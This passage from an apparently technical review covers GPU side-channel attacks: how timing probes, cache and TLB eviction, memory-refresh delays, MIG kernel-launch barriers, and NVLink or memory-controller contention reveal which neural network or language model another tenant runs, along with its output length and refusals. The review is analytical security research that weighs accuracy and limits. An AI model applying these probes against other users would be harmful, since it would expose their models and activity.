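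Each test used only one epoch. Most training runs last many epochs, so a spy could classify several and choose the most common answer. This would correct occasional mistakes, but not a consistent confusion between two similar networks.

Kim and colleagues did not test the attack on inference, where a trained network answers requests. A single request offers far less data. Khodabandehlou and colleagues found that ResNet-50 ran at about half speed when it took turns with a training job, so a request that normally took 5.3 ms would take about 11 ms. A 2.5 ms probe could complete perhaps two or three measurements in that time. A spy might still recognise a pattern across the many similar requests a busy server handles, but it would have to cope with irregular gaps between them.

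These results come from machines on which the victim and the spy were the only significant GPU workloads. The attack was less accurate when other programs ran in the background, especially if their number had changed since profiling.

### What changes under MPS

The scheduler treats all the CUDA programs under MPS as a single program, so it does not switch between them. Kim and colleagues confirmed this by repeating their first experiment with MPS on. When the background program multiplied matrices, the jumps at 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 ms disappeared.

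A spy and a neural network that share an MPS server therefore don't interrupt each other, so TIMESLICE-SANDWICH has nothing to measure. They still compete for hardware, which makes attacks based on contention possible.

MPS works only for CUDA programs, so the GPU still has to alternate between the MPS group and programs that use graphics interfaces such as OpenGL. With the rotating square in the background, Kim and colleagues saw interruptions at the same probe lengths as before.

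A CUDA spy can also identify websites by measuring Chrome's turns on the GPU. This works even under MPS, because Chrome draws web pages with the GPU's graphics functions. When the spy had to choose among 200 popular websites, its first guess was right 92.11% of the time with ordinary time slicing and 93.56% with MPS, so MPS gave the victim no protection here.

A CUDA program can also run outside MPS while others run under it. Bakita and Anderson examined a GPU running three programs, two of them under MPS. Without MPS, each program would get 2 ms out of every 6 ms if all three were busy. With MPS, the two programs inside it share one 2 ms turn, and the third gets the next 2 ms to itself. If the third program were a spy, it could presumably still measure the other two programs' turns, but only as a combined total. Kim and colleagues did not try this against a neural network.

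They ran all their neural network tests without MPS, arguing that deep learning can usually keep a GPU busy by itself and so has little need for it. This argument is more convincing for training than for inference. On an RTX 2080 Ti, Bakita and Anderson found that YOLOv2, an object-detection network, used on average only 40% of the GPU's SMs while processing an image. An operator running several such networks has good reason to use MPS.

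### Browsers and other GPUs

Chrome can be the victim of this attack, but a malicious web page probably cannot carry it out. Kim and colleagues give two reasons, both about what browsers allow JavaScript to do.

The first is that the probe is an empty loop, which a compiler normally removes because it produces no result. The researchers prevented this by turning off optimisation when they compiled their program. A web page cannot do this, because the browser controls how it compiles the page's GPU code.

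The second is the lack of a suitable clock. Earlier browser attacks used the home-made clock described above, a counting thread that stops during the victim's turn. WebGPU, a newer interface that gives web pages access to the GPU, can provide timestamps, but they are optional, and the standard does not guarantee that they line up with the scheduler's switches between programs. Kim and colleagues conclude that a browser version would need new techniques. For now, the spy has to be an ordinary program installed on the machine.

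The researchers expect the attack to work on AMD and Intel GPUs, but they tested only NVIDIA's. Both companies' GPUs use time slicing and offer timing functions similar to CUDA's. Intel's drivers use a 5 ms slice by default, so the probe would have to last slightly longer than that. A longer slice would split fewer of the victim's kernels but give the spy fewer readings per second if the victim used its full slices. How quickly these schedulers switch programs when one runs out of work would also affect whether the patterns are as distinctive as on NVIDIA's GPUs.

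Kim and colleagues also expect the attack to work on machines with several NVIDIA GPUs, since each GPU normally schedules its own programs. The spy would run its probe on the same GPU as the victim. If the victim had spread its network over several GPUs, a single probe would measure only the part running on its GPU.

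## What does contention for memory and on-chip units reveal?

An empty loop measures only how long the victim had the GPU. A probe that reads memory or does arithmetic can also slow down because the victim is using the same hardware, and this might tell the spy what kind of work the victim is doing. Liu et al. and Motta both identified neural networks with such probes. But the programs in their experiments took turns on the GPU, so it is unclear how much of the signal came from contention. Researchers have shown much clearer contention between programs running at the same time under MPS, but they have not used it to tell one network from another.

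### Spying from another virtual machine

Liu and colleagues needed an attack that worked without performance counters, because virtual machines typically can't read them. They used an Intel HD530, a small GPU built into a desktop processor, and divided it into two virtual GPUs, the most its memory allowed. The victim ran in one virtual machine and the spy in the other.

The researchers used the running time of their read, square and write-back probe as a crude replacement for the counters. They chose the 400 statistics for the classifiers by scoring each candidate separately on how closely it was related to the workload. This simple method can miss statistics that help only in combination.

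The victim classified photographs with VGG-16, AlexNet or one of three versions of GoogLeNet. The networks were already trained, because the Intel GPU was too slow for training. The result therefore covers inference, which Kim and colleagues did not test. Four classifiers worked from the same statistics:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
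| Nearest neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AdaBoost | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

AdaBoost's scores match those of a classifier that always recognises two of the models and gives the other three a single label. Its recall would be 1 for three models and 0 for the other two, for an average of 3/5. Its average precision would be (1 + 1 + 1/3)/5, or 0.47, and its average F1 (1 + 1 + 0.5)/5, or 0.50. Liu and colleagues don't say which models AdaBoost confused, but the three versions of GoogLeNet are the obvious candidates. If so, even AdaBoost, the worst classifier, could tell the families apart.

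Everyday activities were slightly harder to identify. The best F1 score for distinguishing an idle desktop, a 4K video and a computer game was 0.95.

Because Intel's virtual GPUs take turns, the probe's delays probably included time spent waiting for its turn as well as contention. The victim can also fill the cache with its own data, so the probe has to fetch its array again on its next turn. Repeating the experiment with an empty loop would have shown how much the memory accesses contributed to the delays. We know that timing can identify networks across virtual machines that take turns on a GPU, but without that comparison we don't know which kind of delay made this possible.

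### The two TEXAS probes

Motta built an attack called TEXAS that measures two of the paths a GPU program can use to fetch data. One probe uses the texture units, which fetch image data for graphics but also serve CUDA programs. The probe fetches random elements from a 1 MB buffer and times each fetch with the cycle counter.

The other probe uses the asynchronous copy path, which NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere generation in 2020. This path copies data from the GPU's main memory to a small working memory inside the SM, and the program can do other work in the meantime. The probe starts four 16-byte copies from a random place in a 256 MB region, then times how long it waits for all four to finish.

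Each probe runs on 32 threads and records the median of their timings, so a few stray values have little effect. The probes would disturb each other if they ran together, so Motta ran them in separate sessions and collected five million readings from each. In a real attack, the victim would have to be doing the same kind of work in both sessions.

The classifier has two branches, one for each probe. Each branch is an LSTM that processes its trace forwards and backwards, and a final stage combines the two outputs. Before classification, software cuts the traces into windows of 256 readings, subtracts each window's average from its readings, and divides the results by the window's standard deviation. As a result, readings of 500, 520 and 540 cycles end up with the same values as readings of 600, 620 and 640. The classifier cannot detect that one victim slowed every fetch by 100 cycles more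 than another, so it has to rely on how the readings change within a window.

### How well TEXAS identified networks

Motta tested 30 workloads, which the thesis calls models, on an RTX 4070. Twenty-five were neural networks and five were cryptocurrency-mining algorithms. The networks ran in both training and inference, most of them on several datasets. Only nine of the networks also ran on an RTX 3050 and an RTX 5070, partly because the RTX 3050 had too little memory for the larger ones.

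The attack first classifies the workload as a convolutional network, transformer, recurrent network, diffusion model or mining. Most language models are transformers, and diffusion models generate images. The F1 score was 0.94 on the RTX 4070. For the other two GPUs, Motta left out mining and trained new classifiers, and the score was 0.91 on each. The most common mistake was confusing transformers with diffusion models, which makes sense because Stable Diffusion relies heavily on attention, the central operation in transformers.

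The texture probe alone scored 0.93 and the copy probe alone scored 0.70. Motta concludes that combining the probes works better than using either alone, but the comparison is unfair because the single-probe classifiers distinguished four categories and the combined classifier distinguished five. The fifth category, diffusion models, was added later. The copy probe may have helped to separate this category, or it may have added very little.

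After identifying the category, the attack uses further classifiers to narrow down the model. The table shows their scores on the RTX 4070 and the score that random guessing would get if all options were equally common.

| Choice | Options | F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU or LSTM (recurrent networks) | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet or MobileNet | 2 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Transformer family: BERT, DeepSeek, Gemma or GPT-2 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
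| Model within the Gemma family | 5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Three DeepSeek models or Qwen2-VL | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Depth of DenseNet | 3 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 or tiny-sd | 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Both scores are 0.63, but the DenseNet result is stronger because guessing among three depths would score about 0.33, while guessing between two diffusion models would score 0.5. The diffusion models were easier to separate on the other GPUs, at 0.76 and 0.81, so a low score on one GPU does not mean that two models are always hard to tell apart.

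Each of these scores is for one step of the identification, not for picking one workload out of 30. To name a Gemma model, the attack has to get the category, the family and the model right. If we treat the F1 scores as accuracies and assume the mistakes are independent, it would succeed about 69% of the time (0.94 × 0.89 × 0.82). The same calculation gives 55% for the depth of a DenseNet. These are rough estimates, because Motta does not report a score for the whole sequence of choices. The victims also included three ResNets, but the classifier for convolutional networks had only DenseNet and MobileNet as labels, so it would have mislabeled a ResNet.

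The scores may also be somewhat optimistic. Motta trained the classifiers on the first 80% of each recording and validated them on the rest, so the training and validation data shared conditions such as the GPU's temperature and the position of the victim's data in memory. Training also kept the version of each classifier that did best on the validation data. Motta set aside recordings of separate runs for a final test, which is closer to what a spy would face, but the 0.94 is a validation score.

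### Did TEXAS measure contention?

Motta launched the victim and the spy as separate processes without MPS, so they should have taken turns on the GPU. Motta accepts that the GPU may have alternated between the two programs, but argues that they still competed because they used the same hardware during overlapping periods. The experiments don't separate the effects of this competition from those of time slicing.

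Waiting for a turn can't be the whole explanation either. *Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that the cycle counter on an RTX 4060 stops during other programs' turns. The RTX 4070 is also an Ada Lovelace card, so its counter should stop too, and if the victim interrupted a fetch, the wait would not appear in the timing. Yet the RTX 4070 gave TEXAS its best score for categories. On the RTX 3050, an Ampere card, the counter should keep running, so the trace could include very long readings that contain a whole turn.

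The victim's use of the L1 cache is also an unlikely source. Zhang and colleagues found that the GPU empties every L1 cache whenever it switches programs, and the texture units fetch their data through the L1 cache.

The L2 cache is a better candidate, because its contents survive the switch. The texture probe's 1 MB buffer fits easily into the L2 cache of an Ada GPU, which is 24 MB even on the smaller RTX 4060. If the victim displaced part of the buffer during its turn, the probe would start slowly and speed up as it reloaded the data. The copy probe's 256 MB region is far too large for the cache, so most of its data would come from main memory whatever the victim did. This would explain why the copy probe did so much worse, although Motta did not test the idea.

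Changes in clock speed could also affect the readings. According to Zhang and colleagues, an RTX 3080 varies its clock between 210 and 2,100 MHz. At top speed, a fetch from the L2 cache takes about 530 cycles, roughly as many as a fetch from main memory at 550 MHz. A demanding victim could therefore change the probe's cycle counts just by changing the clock speed. TEXAS's normalisation would remove a steady change, but not one within a window.

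Motta demonstrated the attack under ordinary time slicing, with both users running programs directly on the machine. Whether the attack works under MPS is unknown. The programs would compete more directly under MPS, but the signal might look quite different.

### Why cache contents are hard to read

On CPUs, a common way to spy through a cache is to fill part of it and check later whether the data is still there. A cache is divided into many small sets of storage slots, and each memory address can go into only one set. If the spy fills a set and later finds some of its data missing, another program must have used an address that belongs to that set. The spy can learn a lot about a program's activity from which sets it uses.

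Checking cache sets works best if the spy can do it often, before the victim has touched much memory. On a time-sliced GPU, the spy can check only when it gets its next turn. Zhang and colleagues found that common GPU workloads access nearly every L2 set within each time slice, so the spy finds almost every set used, whichever program the victim ran. On an RTX 3060, even a victim running only an empty loop left traces in a number of sets, because switching programs also uses the cache.

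Neural networks are particularly bad targets for this method. The L2 cache of an RTX 3080 holds 5 MB, in 2,560 sets of 16 lines each. The fully connected layer in the earlier example has 67 MB of weights, so one pass through it would fill the cache about 13 times.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring how heavily the victim used each set. The spy fills each set's 16 places with its own data, changing seven of the entries and only reading the other nine. After the victim's turn, the spy counts how many of the seven changed entries are gone, giving a score from 0 to 7.

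The spy can make this count without a clock, because NVIDIA's GPUs since the Ampere generation have had an instruction that discards cached data without saving it to memory. The spy changes an entry in the cache, later runs the instruction on it, and reads it back. If the entry was still in the cache, the change is lost and the spy reads the old value. If the victim's data had already pushed the entry out, the GPU saved the change to memory, so the spy reads the new value.

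With this method, the researchers identified which of 50 websites a person was visiting, with an average accuracy of 98.4% to 99.0% on three GPUs. They also recovered many of the keys a user pressed on an on-screen keyboard. They did not test neural networks, and they warn that heavy workloads may always score 7. A variant that reads the nine entries first and then changes the seven can measure heavier use, but it might not be enough for a network that replaces the whole cache many times per turn.

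The spy has to wait for the GPU to switch to the victim and back, so this attack needs time slicing. Like TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, it works against a browser even when MPS is on, but it would not work against a neural network on the same MPS server as the spy.

### Delays from memory refreshes

Programs that run at the same time can disturb each other much more briefly. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a brief delay in the GPU's memory chips caused by a security feature.

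Memory chips store data in rows grouped into banks. Repeatedly reading one row can corrupt the rows next to it, a weakness known as Rowhammer. As a defence, newer chips count how often programs open rows in each part of a bank. When the count reaches a threshold, the memory system can refresh the rows at risk. If the count reaches a higher limit, that part of the bank stops accepting requests until a refresh lowers the count.

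Different programs can have data in the same bank, so they share these counts. The spy repeatedly reads its own data from chosen banks and times each read. A long delay suggests that the victim has been reading a lot of data from the same part of the bank. Each bank had three parts with separate counts on an RTX 4060, and two on an RTX 3070 Ti and an RTX 3080.

An older attack on CPU memory used timing to detect whether a row another program had used was still open. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that this works poorly on GPUs, because the memory controller closes a row after about 100 clock cycles. The delay from a blocked bank is larger and lasts longer, but it still becomes undetectable after three microseconds. Switching programs takes far longer than that, so a time-sliced spy would run too late to detect the delay. The researchers therefore assumed that the spy and the victim shared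 the GPU through MPS.

They recorded 100 traces for each of 20 CUDA programs while the spy watched 64 banks. The average F1 score ranged from 88.6% on an RTX 3080 to 95.4% on an RTX 3070 Ti, compared with about 5% for guessing.

Only one of the 20 programs was a neural network, a small three-layer one from the Rodinia collection, which was also the source of the victim in the 2018 performance-counter attack. Two others multiplied matrices, the main operation in most networks, and the rest did jobs such as sorting numbers and filtering images. The published scores are averages over all 20 programs, so they don't show how often the classifier recognised the network. Telling a neural network from a sorting program is also probably easier than telling VGG-13 from VGG-16, because a network and a sorting program use memory in very different ways.

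A second experiment suggests that the method can detect smaller differences. The victim used the 3D program Blender to render one of 40 characters, always with the same background, camera angle and resolution. The method identified the character with average F1 scores between 94.3% and 98.3% on four GPUs. Two versions of a network might leave similarly distinct patterns, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues did not test this.

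### Contention inside a streaming multiprocessor

If two programs run on the same SM at the same time, they also share its load/store unit, which handles almost every read and write. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* describes two places where their requests can delay each other on the V100, A100 and H100. When a program reads from the GPU's main memory, the unit first checks whether the data is in the L1 cache. It can check for only one read instruction at a time, although a single instruction can fetch data for 32 threads. The unit then accesses the SM's on-chip storage, which can serve at most two read instructions at once.

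The researchers used this contention to send messages between two cooperating programs under MPS. To send a 1, the sender issued reads that kept the unit busy for as long as possible, and to send a 0 it did nothing. The receiver timed its own reads and inferred each bit from the delays. The best rates with errors below 1% were 20 megabits per second on the V100, 27 on the A100 and 44 on the H100.

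Each of the H100's 132 SMs carried its own stream of bits, so the best rate works out at about one bit per SM every three microseconds. A spy that could take readings this often would get more than 800 in the 2.5 ms that a single measurement takes in the time-slice attack, which might be enough to see individual kernels start and stop. But the sender was designed to cause as much contention as possible, and its timing was synchronised with the receiver's. Neither is true of a neural network, so a spy would probably have to average many readings to get a usable signal.

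The study's sabotage tests show that some kernels depend on the load/store unit far more than others. When the attacker kept the unit busy on every SM of an H100, a matrix multiplication ran more than 550 times slower. Adding up a large array took about 20 times as long, while a loop that read no data took only 1.4 times as long. Different layers might therefore slow a probe by different amounts, but this is only a guess, because the tests measured how much the attacker slowed the victim, and a spy would need to measure how much the victim slows the probe.

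The researchers did not try to identify a neural network or any other program from these delays. They recovered encryption keys, but only by timing the encryption kernel directly, which a spy could not do to another user's network.

A spy that used this channel would need MPS and would have to run on the same SM as the victim. Sharing the SM may be difficult if the network's kernels use most of its registers, which hold the values that threads are working on, because the spy's threads need registers too.

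## Does partitioning a GPU, or using separate GPUs, stop the leak?

Partitioning a GPU blocks the attacks described so far but leaves other channels open. On NVIDIA's H100, a spy in one MIG instance identified a language model in another instance about as reliably as Kim and colleagues' spy identified image classifiers on an undivided GPU. Separate GPUs generally leak less about the model. How much they leak depends on how the GPUs are connected and whether the victim moves a lot of data between them or to main memory.

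### What MIG separates

Each MIG instance has its own SMs, part of the L2 cache, memory controllers, and ports on the crossbar, the on-chip network that connects the SMs to the L2 cache. Programs in different instances run at the same time on different SMs, so they don't take turns. A time-slice probe in one instance should therefore take the same time whatever a program in another instance is doing.

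The divided L2 cache blocks attacks that check whether the victim has pushed the spy's data out of a cache set. Gu and colleagues confirmed this on an H100 by filling every L2 set in one instance, running many kinds of GPU activity in another, and counting how much of their data was evicted. Reading, writing and launching kernels in the second instance evicted none of it in 1,000 repetitions.

The one exception was that when a program in any instance closes its context, the GPU empties the L2 cache of every instance. A spy could use this to detect that another program had just ended, but it would learn little about a network, because most programs close their context only once.

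### How kernel launches slow another instance

The researchers used performance counters to find a usable signal. In one instance, they profiled a single-threaded counting loop, which hardly uses memory. With the other instance idle, the profiler counted about 2,000 requests to the L2 cache. When a program in the other instance repeatedly launched small kernels, the count rose to about 43,000, although the loop had not changed.

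Nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers. A barrier makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before its later ones begin. Gu and colleagues believe that launching a kernel makes the GPU issue barriers, and that these trigger work in the L2 cache of every instance. To test this, they ran a program that issued barriers directly. Barriers that covered the whole GPU or the whole system raised the request count in the other instance, but those that covered only one block of threads had no effect.

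The count depended on how often the program launched kernels, but not on how many threads each kernel had. The signal therefore reflects the timing of the launches but does not directly measure how much work each kernel does.

An ordinary user can't read the counters, so the researchers looked for the same effect by timing memory reads. Ordinary reads were 0.6% slower on average while the other instance launched kernels, but individual timings varied too much to be useful. Another kind of read, which appears to enforce a stricter order among memory operations, slowed by 0.7% and gave much steadier timings.

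In the published traces these reads take roughly 1,570 to 1,590 clock cycles, so 0.7% is about 11 cycles. The probe can measure such a small delay because it issues many reads at once and averages their times. The researchers used 12,000 threads, compared with one in Kim and colleagues' empty loop.

### Identifying a language model from its launches

Individual launches come too fast for the spy to separate, so the classifier works from changes in the launch rate. GPT-Neo 1.3B made about 19,000 launches within a three-second trace, an average of at least one every 0.16 ms, which is slightly faster than the spy took readings. The thinned trace had one point per millisecond, so each point covers an average of six or more launches.

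Gu and colleagues took their 20 language models from the Hugging Face library and recorded 6,000 traces in total. Some of the models were decoder-only models, which continue a piece of text, and the others were encoder-decoder models, which translate or summarise text, for example. All the models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, were small by current standards, and they compressed the ones that would not otherwise fit in memory.

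They trained a convolutional network on four-fifths of the traces and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every trace was tested once. The average F1 score was 94.28%, with a precision of 94.42% and a recall of 94.31%. The attack worked slightly better on decoder-only models (94.58%) than on encoder-decoder models (93.71%).

The list included four pairs of models, each made up of two sizes from the same family, such as GPT-Neo 125M and GPT-Neo 1.3B. If the classifier had recognised each family but guessed the size, and made no other mistakes, its average F1 would have been about 80%. The actual score shows that it could usually tell the sizes apart.

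The prompts varied between traces, so the classifier did not just recognise the timing of one answer. But the training and test traces came from the same GPU, with no other programs running and each model handling one request at a time. A real attacker would probably have to profile the models on different hardware and identify them on a busier GPU.

The traces also reveal how much text a language model produces. The model first processes the whole prompt, with long kernels and relatively few launches. It then generates its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, with short kernels and frequent launches. The second stage produces a stronger signal, so the spy can measure how long it lasts. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, this gave the exact number of output tokens 97.4% of the time for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. The researchers could distinguish prompt lengths only in steps of about 15 tokens.

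In some networks, the pattern of kernel launches depends on the user's input as well as on the architecture. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends different tokens through different parts of the network. When Gu and colleagues gave one such model 20 prompts of equal length, a classifier distinguished them with an F1 score of 99%. An attacker would have to know the possible prompts in advance.

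### Why the result depends on the generation of GPU

The attack also worked on the H200, which, like the H100, is a Hopper GPU. It did not work on the older A100 and A30. On those GPUs, a barrier in one instance still slows reads in another, but launching a kernel does not produce barriers.

Copying memory does produce them, but GPT-Neo 1.3B made only 905 memory copies in the inference pass with about 19,000 launches, so a spy on an A100 would have less than a twentieth as many events to observe. Gu and colleagues suggest that a program that copies memory very often could still be at risk, but they did not demonstrate such an attack.

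The newer version of MIG is therefore more vulnerable here, even though NVIDIA designed it to support confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate a customer's work. The researchers could not test MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released the required driver.

Updating the driver did not stop the attack, which worked with versions released between August 2024 and July 2025. NVIDIA told the researchers that its Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, isolate instances better and weaken the signal. The researchers did not report a test on Blackwell, so we don't know how accurately a spy could identify a model there.

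### The address cache that MIG left shared

The A100 and A30 have a weakness of their own in how they translate the virtual addresses that programs use into physical ones. They keep recent translations in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that these GPUs have three levels of TLB and that MIG leaves the last level shared by all instances.

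A spy can fill part of the shared TLB with its own translations and later time its memory accesses to see which ones have been evicted. On the A30, an access took fewer than 850 cycles if the translation was in any of the TLBs and more than 1,250 if it was missing from all of them.

Once a network is running, though, it rarely needs the shared TLB, because the second-level TLB can cover up to 64 GB of memory and no MIG instance on these GPUs has more than 40 GB. The victim uses the shared TLB mostly while it starts up and loads its model and data.

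The researchers used these start-up patterns to identify the victim's machine-learning framework, the software used to build and train its network. The victim trained ResNet-50 with one of six frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, while the spy recorded the first 30 seconds from another instance. With 100 recordings of each framework, the classifier identified the framework correctly every time.

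In the published test, the attack identified only the framework, although Gu and colleagues describe it as identifying convolutional networks. The same classifier still identified the framework correctly when the victim trained VGG-16 instead. With PyTorch, changing the network barely changed the pattern, which suggests that a spy would struggle to tell PyTorch networks apart this way. The change was more noticeable with TensorFlow, so a spy might be able to tell those networks apart.

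According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA says Hopper GPUs no longer have this TLB channel. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) uses TLBs to spy between virtual machines that take turns on one GPU, but it targets web pages and a video game, not neural networks.

### Watching the cache of a linked GPU

Giving each user a whole GPU removes the competition for SMs, but many large servers connect their GPUs with NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct link, which lets a program on one GPU read another GPU's memory. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) found that on a DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs, data a program reads over NVLink goes into the L2 cache of the GPU that owns the memory.

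A spy on one GPU can therefore use another GPU's cache. It reserves memory on the victim's GPU, reads enough of it to fill particular cache sets, and later times how long it takes to reread that data over the link. A read took about 630 cycles if the data was still in the cache and about 950 if another program had displaced it.

This spy can keep checking the cache sets while the victim runs because, unlike a spy on a time-sliced GPU, it doesn't have to wait for its turn.

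In the main test, the classifier identified which of six programs the victim was running in 99.91% of 7,200 trials. The six were sample programs from NVIDIA's toolkit, for tasks such as adding vectors and multiplying matrices, and none was a neural network. They are probably much easier to tell apart than two similar networks. In a preliminary experiment on a real network, the average number of cache misses rose with the number of neurons in a hidden layer.

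The attack also requires permission to reserve memory on the victim's GPU. A spy on a shared server might have that permission, but normally wouldn't if the operator assigned that GPU exclusively to the victim.

### Timing the traffic on NVLink

When a network runs on several GPUs, the GPUs exchange data, and this traffic can slow down other programs using the same link. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) measured this slowdown by repeatedly copying 256 bytes from one GPU to another. Even a four-byte transfer by a second program over the link at the same time could make the copy take over 10% longer.

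They tried to identify 18 programs from these delays: eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks, ranging from a simple regression model to VGG16 and ResNet-50. The networks were training with data parallelism, in which every GPU has a copy of the network and processes part of each batch. The GPUs then combine their results to keep the copies the same.

The amount of data the GPUs exchange depends largely on the number of weights. The standard VGG16 has about 138 million, which take up about 550 MB at four bytes each. ResNet-50 has about 26 million, or roughly 100 MB. This difference probably helps the classifier tell the two apart, although the researchers did not test how much.

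The highest F1 score in the paper, 97.78%, came from a spy that also read NVLink's performance counters. An ordinary user cannot read them on a machine with NVIDIA's restriction in place. The researchers also reported scores for timing alone, and the table gives the best of their three classifiers in each case:

| GPUs used by the victim | Machine | Timing only | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|
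| 2 | DGX-1 | 82.69% | 92.22% |
| 2 | Google Cloud | 96.77% | 97.78% |
| 4 | DGX-1 | 88.04% | 95.43% |
| 4 | Google Cloud | 89.17% | 88.60% |
| 8 | DGX-1 | 82.27% | 90.91% |
| 8 | Google Cloud | 73.41% | 85.40% |

Guessing among 18 programs would be right about 6% of the time, so timing alone was effective in every set-up. Each test had only 180 traces, ten per program, so a difference of one percentage point is about two traces. The counters made no clear difference with two or four GPUs on Google Cloud but helped considerably in the other four set-ups.

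On Google Cloud, the timing score fell as the victim used more GPUs. The spy monitored only one link, so it may have missed more of the traffic in the larger setups. The DGX-1 did not show the same steady decline.

These scores are averages over the networks and the simulations, so they don't show how often the spy named the right network. The experiment did not cover the newer versions of NVLink in the A100 and later GPUs, or inference, which may send much less data between GPUs.

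The researchers carried out a separate attack between two virtual machines on Google Cloud, each with its own GPUs. The spy could not cause contention with the victim, so it had no useful delays to measure. It used performance counters instead, and its target was 3D rendering, so the attack is not evidence that timing can identify a neural network across virtual machines with separate GPUs.

### Congestion between the GPU and the host

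GPUs without NVLink still exchange data with the CPU and main memory, usually over a connection called PCIe. Miao and colleagues found that the MIG instances of a partitioned GPU share its PCIe bandwidth dynamically, so transfers by one instance can slow those of another.

To measure the slowdown reliably, a spy has to keep the connection busy. *LockedDown* (Side, Yao and Zhang) found that ordinary transfers used only about 30% of the available bandwidth, because CUDA first had to copy the data into page-locked memory, which the operating system cannot move. Transfers of data already in page-locked memory used more than 77%. The resulting delays were steady enough to identify which websites a person visited, with up to 95.2% accuracy.

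That study did not target neural networks. Side and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues, working independently at about the same time, used PCIe congestion to steal information about neural networks. The devices in that attack shared PCIe lanes, the physical data paths of the connection. Side and colleagues argue that such sharing is uncommon because a GPU usually has its own lanes to the CPU.

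For a PCIe attack to work, the victim also has to transfer a lot of data. A network that fits in GPU memory can load its weights once and then exchange only inputs and results with the host. GPT-Neo 1.3B has about 2.6 GB of weights, while a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes only 8 KB at eight bytes per token. Gu and colleagues point out that the earlier PCIe attacks on networks assumed the victim was either training or running a model too big for GPU memory, which had to keep fetching weights from the host.

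### Main memory under two separate GPUs

The channel that Song and colleagues described requires only that the two GPUs use the same memory controller, the hardware that handles requests to the server's main memory. The channel works without NVLink or shared PCIe lanes.

When a GPU writes to main memory, a unit called the IOMMU translates the addresses and checks that the GPU may use them. It keeps recent translations in a small cache. If the GPU writes to many different pages, the translation is often missing from the cache, and the IOMMU has to look it up in tables in main memory. These lookups add to the traffic at the memory controller and delay the spy's reads.

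This would explain why the same amount of traffic delayed the spy more when the victim spread it over a larger region. At 4 GB/s, the delay increased until the region reached about 24 MiB and then levelled off, presumably because most translations were missing from the cache by then.

The researchers checked the explanation by turning off the IOMMU's address translation. With translation on, the victim's traffic delayed the spy by 70 to 79 ns. The delay disappeared when they turned translation off and returned to 70 ns when they turned it back on. Each GPU had its own IOMMU unit and translation cache, so the delay could not come from competition for a shared translation cache.

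They also used a server with two memory controllers. When the victim and the spy used the same controller, the spy's reads took 336 ns longer than the usual 845 ns. When they used different controllers, the difference was only 0.3 ns. Repeating the test with the spy on the other controller gave almost the same result.

The second experiment is strong evidence that the contention occurs at the memory controller. The role of the table lookups is less certain, because the researchers could not observe the lookups directly and turning off translation may also have changed how the data travelled.

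The effect is strong only when the GPU writes to main memory. In a test with a 256 MiB region, writes delayed the spy by 80 ns and reads by less than 1 ns. This limits what the spy can learn about networks, because a GPU running a model stored partly in main memory mostly reads weights from that memory and writes little to it. With one such model, the researchers measured about 8 GB/s going to the GPU, only 1 GB/s coming back, and a spy delay of about 6 ns.

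### What the memory channel reveals about a language model

Song and colleagues used the delays to work out how long a language model took to answer, and from that the length of the answer. They tested five models that kept some of their data in main memory: three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran them on the server with two memory controllers, where the signal was much stronger than on their workstation.

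The spy's estimates of output length had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the true lengths, and between 0.95 and 0.998 for individual models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the spy had ordered all the answers correctly from shortest to longest. These figures cover runs in which the spy could separate one request from the next and the researchers had fixed the answer lengths. When the model ended its answers on its own, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

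The spy estimated the model's output length, not its architecture. It measured how long the model was active, and it needed an earlier run with known answer lengths to convert this time into a number of tokens. On most of the models, a simple measure of how busy the victim was sorted answers into short, medium and long just as well.

The same timings sometimes revealed whether a model had refused a request. The spy was right 95.5% of the time for the smallest Qwen model, weighting refusals and answers equally, because that model's refusals were shorter than its answers. It did not work for Mistral 7B, which usually answered the prompts the researchers expected it to refuse.

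Recovering the architecture would be much harder. In a test with five sizes of memory region, a single measurement carried 0.86 bits of information about which size the victim was using. Picking one of 20 equally likely networks takes about 4.3 bits. Combining many measurements would help a spy only if they added new information. In one of the experiments, the probe took at most about 800 measurements per second, so many layers would start and finish between two readings.

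In a more typical production system, the spy did no better than chance even at telling whether the victim's model was running. This was true in all four configurations the researchers tested, which ran a 7-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a program for serving language models, with LMCache, which moves some of the model's intermediate results to main memory. In one configuration, the GPU's writes peaked at 8.47 GB/s, but they came in bursts of about 16 ms and their average rate was low.

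Tests with artificial traffic support this explanation. The researchers detected no delay when the average rate was below about 2 GB/s, and steadier traffic produced a stronger signal. Another serving program, SGLang, did leak output length when they configured it to keep weights in main memory. It wrote steadily at about 6 GB/s, and the rank correlation was 0.996. But the SGLang and vLLM tests used different machines, so the bursts may not account for the whole difference.

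### Which arrangements leak most about the model?

The table ranks the arrangements by how much researchers have learned about the network itself through timing. The ranking doesn't count findings about what a user asked or how long the answer was.

| Rank | Arrangement | Most that timing has revealed about the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate MIG instances on an H100 or H200 | Which of 20 language models was running (F1 of 94.28%) |
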